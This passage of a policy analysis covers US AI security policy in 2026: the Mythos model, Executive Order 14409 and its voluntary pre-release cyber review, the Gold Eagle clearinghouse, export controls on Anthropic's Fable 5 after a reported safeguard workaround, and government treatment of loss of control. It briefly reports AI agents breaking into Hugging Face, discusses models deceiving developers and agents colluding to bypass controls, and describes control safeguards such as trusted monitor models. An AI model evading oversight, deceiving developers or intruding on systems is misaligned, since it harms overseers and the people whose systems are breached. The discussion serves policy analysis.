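Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day of the Mythos announcement, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, and described the model's abilities as a "step function change". Shortly before the release, he and Vice President JD Vance had questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, joined Bessent in meetings with Anthropic. Large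 banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. In the Senate, Kevin Warsh, Trump's nominee to lead the Federal Reserve, said that the central bank had to be proactive about cyber risks from AI.

### Why cyber changed the administration's policy

In February 2025, Vance told a Paris summit that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety". By May 2026, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* was reporting that the White House might give the government a formal role in vetting new models. The change was sharper because the Pentagon had declared Anthropic, which built Mythos, a "supply chain risk" only two months earlier. Officials were now drafting guidance that would let agencies use the company's new models anyway.

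The administration had known about biological risk for as long as cyber risk, and had written about it in the Action Plan, so knowledge of the danger cannot explain why it treated the two differently. The quality of the evidence probably explains much of the difference. An engineer can reproduce a software flaw in an afternoon and show it to a cabinet secretary, whereas nobody can safely demonstrate that a model helps people make a pathogen. Bessent also heard from banks, which have money at stake, employ many security specialists and speak to the Treasury often.

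Cyber defence also suited the administration's existing aims. Giving American companies early use of a powerful model is a way to promote AI, so officials could act on the danger without appearing to adopt Biden's policy. Chinese competition made delay look risky. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already matched Mythos and that Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up, so Anthropic's restraint could give defenders only a limited time.

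In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) predicted that advanced AI hacking abilities would become widely available in less than a year, despite companies' restrictions. Their joint statement, signed by senior officials from CISA and the NSA, warned that "the timeline is not years, it is months", CyberScoop reported. The agencies cited no classified evidence for the forecast, so outsiders have to judge it mainly by how quickly rivals matched Mythos.

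### The defensive half of order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. One half sets up a voluntary review of models before release. The other half, section 2, gives agencies the following tasks for defending computer systems.

| Task | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending classified and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems and the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) | 2 July |
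| Issue directives and guidance to defend civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defensive services, and help infrastructure operators get tools | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director | 2 July |
| Check whether existing grants could pay for AI that detects flaws | White House budget office | 2 July |
| Expand the hiring of cyber specialists through the Tech Force programme | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

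CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, which civilian federal agencies must follow. The directive CISA issued after the order encourages agencies to prioritize repairs by the demonstrated risk of each flaw, because treating every flaw as equally urgent would overwhelm them, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein. Such directives generally do not bind private companies, which own much of the country's infrastructure.

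The order directs CISA to make it easier for state and local authorities and operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" to obtain security tools, including, where appropriate, the most capable cyber models. These are sensible recipients because they face the same attackers as large firms but have far fewer defenders. However, access to a model does little for a hospital with no one to run it, and a list of flaws does not help a utility whose control equipment no longer receives updates. Wider access also adds risk, because each additional organisation with a powerful model is another place where an attacker might steal a login.

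The order provides no new money for any of this. Trump asked only whether existing programmes had funds that officials could redirect, although the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes the grant provision as a new programme. By early December, the administration appeared to have published no figures on how many hospitals, banks or utilities had received tools.

### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days after its deadline. It addresses the volume of software flaw reports, which AI tools produce faster than people can read them. Many reports describe the same flaw, and some describe flaws that do not exist. Meanwhile, attackers can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack within minutes. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) cites a finding by the security company Mandiant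 that patches arrive an average of seven days after attackers exploit the flaws.

Reports enter through VINCE, an existing online system at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software sorts them, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws for decades, can then contact the supplier and coordinate disclosure. The supplier writes a patch, and the government tells agencies and infrastructure operators which patches matter most. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw. At the launch, officials did not name the agency that would run it from day to day.

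The specialists whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were most hopeful about the last stage. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are attacking, so it can tell operators which flaws to repair first. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought a well-run clearinghouse could be valuable to the volunteers who maintain free software and struggle to keep up with reports of flaws.

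She was doubtful about the order's instruction to coordinate scanning, because researchers around the world will keep looking for flaws wherever they like and the government can avoid duplication only among those who choose to take part. She also warned that a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract the hackers it is meant to defeat. Companies also have legal worries. The 2015 law that protects them from some lawsuits when they share threat information was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, and Wiley Rein advised participants to look for protection in their contracts in case it expired.

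Several critics objected to the Treasury's leadership. The department had political momentum after Mythos and close relations with the banks, but software maintainers and security researchers are used to working with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, saw no need for a government clearinghouse, since IBM, the Linux Foundation and others had started their own. He works for a company in this market, which may colour his view. The best reason for a public clearinghouse is that private ones have no access to secret intelligence about attackers.

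### Whether the government has the staff

CISA is involved in nearly everything described above. It writes the directives, helps run Gold Eagle and is supposed to help small operators get tools. Yet according to Horizon, by June 2026 the agency had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director. Horizon was advertising a new government fellowship in the same article, so it has an interest in drawing attention to shortages, but losses this large matter regardless. Stamos added that the administration had ended one of CISA's main channels for working with industry and frozen many of its partnerships, and argued that restoring the agency would achieve more than creating alternatives to it.

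The CERT Coordination Center is another bottleneck. Moussouris said it did not have the money for enough analysts and that reports could wait for weeks or months. In late October, Jay Gazlay, CISA's acting head of vulnerability management, said that Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. As a rough illustration, suppose 200,000 reports arrive in a year, software discards 95 percent of them, and each of the remaining 10,000 takes an analyst ten hours to resolve with the supplier. That is 100,000 hours of work, or a year's labour for about 55 people. In this example, automatic sorting reduces the need for specialists but does not remove it.

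Gazlay advised agencies to ignore most flaws and concentrate on systems connected to the internet and flaws that attackers were already using. His team also showed that a low ranking can be wrong by using a frontier model to turn a minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code on the machine. He added that intruders still mostly enter critical infrastructure with familiar methods, which better login controls and separated networks would stop. Those basic measures may help a small utility more than access to an advanced model.

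The administration therefore has a directive and a working intake system. The White House (2026) said at the July launch that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but by early December officials appear to have published no count of flaws repaired or attacks prevented. Moussouris had urged them in August to record a baseline, because without one nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped.

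Meanwhile, breaches of the government's own systems continued. In November, intruders entered part of the network of the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and the department took some systems offline. Nothing made public shows that the intruders used AI. There is stronger evidence of AI use in a separate breach of an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Investigators believed those hackers may have used an AI tool called ARTEX, according to New York Times reporting relayed by The Post Millennial's *Treasury Dept.'s financial crimes unit hit in ‘cybersecurity incident’*.

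### AI that fails inside a bank

Order 14409 does not address AI that malfunctions inside infrastructure, which Biden's guidelines had treated as a separate category. The problem became pressing in finance as customers began giving AI agents access to their accounts. At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Rebekah Jurata, a Treasury nominee, who should pay if an agent makes a transfer the customer did not authorise. He also asked what would happen if many agents, each told to avoid risk, withdrew money from banks at the same moment. That would be a bank run caused by agents following their instructions, with no hacker or faulty model involved.

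FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reported that Jurata took no position on liability and promised to coordinate with other regulators under existing law. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, wants agents kept out of accounts for now because a fraudster could trick one into emptying them. In September, by contrast, Bessent told a House committee that AI companies should be liable for what they build. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had already issued a framework in November for banks' use of AI, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*.

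### The cryptography statement

On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Cryptography protects bank transfers and private messages, and lets a power station's equipment check that a software update is genuine. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not identify the affected systems, so outsiders cannot check that assessment.

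A few days earlier, Anthropic had published research in which a powerful model made theoretical progress against lattice cryptography. A lattice is a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and the method's security depends on how hard it is to find the grid point nearest to a given position. Practical systems use grids with extra structure, which keeps the keys short but may give an attacker a pattern to exploit. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's security but lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that it was unclear whether the agencies had this work in mind, and that the NSA referred to several companies.

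The finding is awkward because lattices are the government's main replacement for older encryption. RSA, which protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could do that quickly. Adversaries can record encrypted messages now and read them when such a machine exists. The federal standards for quantum-resistant encryption also include a signature method that doesn't use lattices.

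The NSA kept the lattice standards and told operators of classified and military networks to adopt quantum-resistant encryption faster. It also told them to remove several unapproved methods, without saying that anyone had broken them, and suggested a stronger form of RSA as a stopgap for equipment they could not yet upgrade. The guidance is defensible because a large quantum computer would defeat RSA, while the new results against lattices are still theoretical. But operators replacing hardware now would be wise to choose equipment that can switch methods again.

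Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the faster timetable the same day, according to The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026). The administration had reversed itself on this subject too. In June 2025 Trump dropped Biden's instruction that agencies ask for quantum-resistant products once they were widely available. A year later he signed Executive Order 14412, which requires the most important federal systems to use quantum-resistant methods for exchanging keys by 2030 and for digital signatures by 2031, and gives agencies until 2035 to finish. Private infrastructure operators are to get help with the change.

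## The June 2026 order and review of models before release

Executive Order 14409 also set up a way for the government to examine the most capable models before anyone outside the developer can use them. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, twelve days after he called off the signing of an earlier draft. Participation is voluntary, but ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone.

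### From the May draft to the signed order

In late April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for reviewing models. Axios reported that the options included a formal government review, but that some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, described a stricter process. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him saying that companies should release risky models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration can refuse to approve a drug, so his comparison implied that the government could keep a model off the market.

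The draft prepared for Trump's signature contained no such power. It invited companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release, according to a copy obtained by Gizmodo and described in *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. The Treasury would have run the programme with support from the NSA and other agencies, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had put off deciding what to do if a model did badly in review.

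OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to Politico reporting cited in The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Critics outside the industry objected to vetting altogether. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argued that safety standards should come from developers' experience and that a licensing system would protect established companies from new competitors.

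Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had contacted Trump beforehand. Musk called this false and said Trump spoke to him only after deciding not to sign. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump’s AI order?* reported that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because a senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had called Trump that morning without warning the staff. Earlier in the week, Sacks had told officials he could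 accept the order.

Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* gives the fullest account of the argument. Sacks and the executives reportedly warned that companies would feel compelled to seek clearance whatever the order said, for fear of the consequences of going ahead without it. Sacks added that reviews might delay even small updates, that a later administration could use the system harshly, and that delays would help China. Officials answered that minor updates would not need review and that the order could not bind a later president anyway. Some also argued that, without a review, China could use newly released American models to attack American infrastructure.

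The officials are right that a later president could write a stricter order with or without this one, but doing so would be easier with a working review system already in place. Sacks made this point on his podcast, where he accused "doomers" of using Mythos to build permanent machinery in Washington. He also said that pre-release approval would solve a problem that didn't exist, since companies were already withholding models like Mythos. That argument is weaker because it depends on every developer continuing to withhold them.

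The worry that a 90-day review would delay releases had some merit. Anthropic released its next major models 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, so a full review could have taken longer than the time between one model and the next.

According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the signed order cut the maximum period of government access from 90 days in the May draft to 30, and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult. The shorter period answered much of the complaint about delay, but neither change addressed Sacks's warning that companies would feel compelled to take part.

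### The steps in section 3

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of cyber ability and design a voluntary framework with developers. They had to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. As the order describes it, a review works like this:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model".
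2. Officials measure the model's cyber capabilities with the classified benchmark. They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
3. They compare the result with a threshold set by the NSA director, who consults the national cyber director, the science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect trade secrets and guard against theft, including by insiders.
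5. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The order is not entirely clear about who decides whether a particular model qualifies. Trump assigned "such a determination" to the NSA director in a sentence about the threshold, but elsewhere wrote only that developers would ask the federal government. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads this as giving the director the final decision on each model, which is probably how it will work in practice.

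Many summaries also misstate the 30 days, which in the White House text come before release to the trusted partners. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes them as the 30 days before public release. The public could wait considerably longer than 30 days, because Trump set no limit on how long partners may have a model to themselves.

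The order does not require a developer to change or delay a model that does badly. Trump also kept a clause from the May draft stating that section 3 does not allow agencies to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The White House denied that it was overseeing models and said that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". Two senators thought the order was too weak. Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted to make reporting mandatory, and Bernie Sanders, an independent, said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

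The clause against licensing applies only to section 3, a limit that soon became important. Section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work.

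On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It therefore suspended both models for everyone.

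The export controls alone caused the suspension. Mythos 5 partly returned on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement. He lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed the decision to lift them.

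The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides describe the finding differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic said the technique led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. It tested eight other models, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and said all of them could produce the same demonstration.

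Anthropic has an interest in playing down the finding, but it gave a more specific account than the government, which released no evidence against it. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). Anthropic also said that CAISI had examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, officials either overrode CAISI, the agency best placed to judge, or did not wait for its view.

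### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), but the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

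Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

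Applying these powers to Fable 5 raised several problems. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Customers who send questions to Fable 5 don't receive its weights or code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power. A rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence services was also an odd basis for denying access to Canadians.

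Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that the risk of foreign intelligence services misusing the models had some basis in fact, given what the models could reportedly do, but it questions how far the department stretched its powers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing, among other things, that it exceeded those powers. Because Lutnick withdrew the controls, a court may never need to decide whether it did.

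### How voluntary the system is

The review framework under section 3 did not exist yet, so the export controls were not a penalty for refusing a review. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that before the launch it had worked with American and British officials, among others, to test the safeguards for thousands of hours. So a company could volunteer for testing and still lose the right to sell its model three days after release. But an anonymous White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". By this account, officials first asked informally and then used legal force when that failed.

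Anthropic made new commitments to secure the return of Fable 5. It trained an additional filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though the filter also refused more harmless coding requests. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded that the company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised designated agencies early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for government testing. It described these promises as partly a continuation of earlier work, but it made them while the government was deciding whether to let it sell its best model.

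OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 that month is further evidence of pressure. On 26 June the company released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch and limited the release at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Axios reported that officials cleared the wider release on 8 July. OpenAI received no export letter, but it had just seen a competitor's main product become unavailable for two weeks.

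Critics from different political camps concluded that the government was now licensing models in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal Center for American Progress, agreed, and argued that Trump could use secret decisions about releases and partners to reward friends and punish opponents. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had a similar worry about the selection of partners. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk, so it was natural to suspect that politics played a part, though nobody has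 shown that it did.

"Licensing" overstates the government's legal power. A licensing law would forbid every unapproved release, whereas participation today is voluntary in the sense that a developer breaks no law by releasing a model without asking. But after June, a large developer could not safely assume that refusing would have no consequences. Sacks had predicted something close to this, though he feared what a future administration might do with the system, and the pressure came from the administration he had served.

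Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with clear rules and a fair process. The Atlantic Council proposes that officials produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm before suspending a public model and send it to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials had new evidence. Under these rules, the government might still have restricted Fable 5, but Anthropic could have contested a stated reason instead of negotiating in private.

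### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Semafor reported that officials said they had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, asked whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The answer matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute also tests models before release.

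The best public information about its scope comes from people who spoke anonymously to Politico. They said it would cover only the top products of American developers and exempt cheaper ones. This would spare most companies and releases, consistent with what officials had told Sacks in May. Exempting cheaper models would be a mistake if one turned out to be nearly as good at hacking, as often happens within months.

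GPT-5.6 remains the clearest known case of officials influencing when a model was released by making a request, and it came before the framework was ready. OpenAI said at the time that it was helping the administration develop a "repeatable process for future model releases". Without the framework's text or a list of reviewed models, outsiders can learn whether a later release went through the framework only if the company or the government tells them.

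### Cyber ability or computing power

Under Trump's order, federal attention to a model depends on what the model can do, whereas under Biden's 2023 order it depended on how much computation was used to train the model.

| | 2023 compute threshold | 2026 cyber threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Cyber capabilities above a classified level |
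| When a company can know | Before training begins | After officials test a model and share the result |
| Duty on the company | Mandatory reports on training, security and test results | None |
| Dangers covered | Test results on biological weapons, software flaws, use of tools and self-replication | Cyberattacks |
| What the public can see | The threshold, but not the reports | Neither the threshold nor the results |

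The cyber threshold is better than a compute threshold at identifying models with dangerous hacking abilities. A benchmark can catch a model trained efficiently enough to stay below 10^26 operations. It can also measure how much a reasoning model improves by working on a problem for hours, if testers give the model that long.

The cyber threshold does not cover a model that has ordinary hacking skills but knows a great deal about pathogens. It also misses any model whose developer chooses not to submit it, at least until release, when officials could test it like anyone else. Because the government gets access before a planned release to partners, a company could keep a powerful model for its own use and never reach the point of offering it to the government. Biden's reporting duty applied once a company planned to train a model, so it covered one kept for internal use if the training run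 was large enough.

These differences are a reason to use both measures, with computation as the first filter, as Heim and Koessler had recommended. Trump kept the tests but dropped the computation filter. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a similar combination, in which a public screen would be based on computation or capability and the detailed tests would be kept secret.

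### Secrecy, the NSA and the focus on cyber

The best reason to classify the benchmark is that adversaries could use a published one to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect, as Hickok, who criticises the secrecy, acknowledges. A developer could also train a model on published questions, and its score would then mean little. A Semafor columnist defended the secrecy on other grounds. He argued that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the practical purpose of the reviews is to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber abilities, and that it would want to keep those abilities private.

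The government could publish the threshold without releasing the test, by describing the kinds of attack a model must be able to carry out to qualify. De Mooy points out that export rules have for decades listed the key lengths at which encryption needs a licence, while officials kept their methods of assessment classified. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress. A company may accept a secret test if it learns its own result, but legislators and the public cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

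Hickok's other main objection is that the NSA, an intelligence agency, would judge the country's most capable AI systems, and that the government would help choose who else gets them first. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both breaks into foreign computer systems and defends American ones, and a model that finds unknown flaws is useful for both. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, still supports giving the NSA the lead in evaluating national security risks. The agency knows better than any civilian agency what a skilled attacker can do, and Biden had also assigned it the classified cyber tests in his 2024 memorandum.

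The Atlantic Council would give the lead to CAISI and let the Commerce Department's export office restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding. This would separate testing from enforcement and make more of the evaluation public, but the think tank considers CAISI underfunded for the job. It also warns that companies may stop sharing information if what they disclose can lead to a ban. The administration also circulated a separate draft order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

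People with different concerns objected to the focus on cyber. Biometric Update's *Trump’s frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* pointed out that the order offers few protections for privacy, civil liberties or consumers. Leaving those subjects out of a security review is defensible, since they would need different tests and mostly different agencies. Leaving out biological weapons is harder to justify, because the administration's own AI Action Plan had named them among the dangers that frontier models might soon create.

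The narrow scope is practical. Testers can check whether a model broke into a computer, and officials had only 60 days and an urgent cyber problem to deal with. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its separate agreements with developers. But those agreements set no public threshold at which a model's biological knowledge should delay its release, and order 14409 does not direct anyone to create one.

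## Loss of control and misalignment in government documents

Under Trump's June 2026 order, federal review of a model depends on its hacking ability. Biden's 2023 order had raised a separate question, whether a developer could stop its model. Officials continued to address this question, but they assigned less work on it than on weapons or cyberattacks and often described it as misuse by a person. Developers' ability to stop their models became a practical concern in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing AI models.

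### One clause in the 2023 order

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples of dangerous abilities. The third is "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The wording does not specify whether the model or its user evades control. Researchers who worry about misalignment would think of a model that deceives its own developer, for example by behaving well only during testing. But "permitting" also fits a criminal who uses a model to hide from the authorities. This second reading is plausible because the other two examples, on weapons and cyberattacks, mainly concern human attackers. Biden did not mention misalignment, which would have explained why a model might evade control.

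The clause put the problem into a legal definition, but officials received few related tasks. Weapons had their own subsection with deadlines, as did infrastructure and cyber defence, but evasion of control did not. The Energy Department had 270 days to plan tools for testing models for at least nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy threats, a list that did not include evasion of control. Section 4, on safety and security, set up no research programme on keeping AI under control.

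The exception was the reporting duty, which required developers to share any results they had from tests of "self-replication or propagation". A model could also escape control by misleading its developer, without copying itself. The interim list of tests did not include deception, the only method of escaping control that the definition names.

### How evasion became misuse

Biden's order also called for guidelines on managing the risks of these models, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute published a first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. A footnote quotes the clause on human control in full, but the main text lists "aid deception and obfuscation" among the ways people might deliberately misuse a model. The institute thus replaced the risk of a model escaping oversight with the risk of a person using a model to deceive others. It also suggested known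 risks for developers to consider, naming weapons, cyberattacks and abusive sexual images but not deception.

The method in the draft does not cover misaligned models. A developer first lists threat profiles, each consisting of a dangerous capability, a person or group who might exploit it, and the harmful task they might accomplish. The developer then estimates the damage, decides how much risk is unacceptable, and plans safeguards or changes to the release. Harm that no person intends does not fit any such profile. Some of the advice would still help, such as measuring a model's abilities repeatedly during development, but teaching a model to refuse criminals' requests is little protection against a model that acts without a request.

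The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had praised the White House's 2016 report, welcomed the draft in its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but noted the need for future guidance on accidents and misalignment.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was more open about what it left out of the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, published in January 2025. It removed deception from the list of misuse scenarios and noted that the guidance does not cover "accidental AI harms to public safety". It also added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. A document about misuse can reasonably exclude accidents, but a model that deceives its developer fits neither category well, because nobody is misusing it and behaviour that works as a strategy is hard to call an accident.

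*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, described AI agents that drift from their authorised task and might collude with other agents to bypass controls. It called this an "underdeveloped" area of research and suggested placing it under the institute's objective on monitoring misuse, apparently because that was the closest available heading.

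### Autonomy in the 2024 memorandum

In NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), Biden wrote that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" if AI systems lacked protections, and defined AI safety to include the "unintended behavior of AI models". That definition covers misalignment, though the word does not appear in the memorandum.

Biden also ordered the AI Safety Institute to examine, in its first round of tests under the memorandum, whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" and whether they could automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. Automated development matters because people might not be able to review new models as fast as AI systems produced them. That autumn, the American and British institutes were already testing a related skill, how well models could improve a machine-learning system.

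Other parts of the memorandum focused on misuse. Biden told the institute to write guidance on measuring biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, but did not list autonomy among the required topics. The institute had to warn developers about capabilities that "could be used to harm public safety significantly". That wording fits awkwardly with a model that might cause harm without anyone using it to do so, although the institute could still have reported such a model.

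Eight departments and agencies were to prioritize research on AI safety and trustworthiness. This research "may include" interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, and formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that software has a given property. Biden specified no funding for either, so agencies would have had to pay for the work from their own budgets.

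### The Action Plan's engineering problem

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan states the technical difficulty more plainly than any of the other documents: "Today, the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood." Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, so they struggle to predict what it will do next. This unpredictability makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

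The plan recommended that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) lead a technology programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, with help from CAISI and the National Science Foundation. Researchers generally use "AI control" for safeguards meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them, such as having a second, more trusted model check its actions. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a system fail. The plan also proposed giving all three subjects priority in the next national research strategy, and holding a hackathon where academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

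This research proposal is more specific than Biden's list of topics that agencies' research might include, but it is still a recommendation without a budget. Its stated purpose is to let the military and other security agencies use AI to its full potential. Research for that purpose could also help prevent loss of control, because people need to understand a model's inner workings both to rely on it in combat and to find out whether it is deceiving them. But when money is short, a programme that officials judge by military usefulness might concentrate on making models dependable at particular tasks and spend little on detecting models that perform those tasks well while hiding something.

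The plan's section on testing frontier models names cyberattacks, weapons and new security vulnerabilities, but not loss of control. CAISI was to look for "backdoors and other malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems, but the plan does not propose the same search in American ones. A passage on incident response comes closer to addressing loss of control, because it calls for agencies to prepare for AI systems that fail. However, it treats failure as a service interruption for responders to contain.

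### Human control of military AI

A military chooses which decisions to hand to a machine, so officials can forbid it in advance from handing over some of them. The Biden White House did this in its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied NSM-25.

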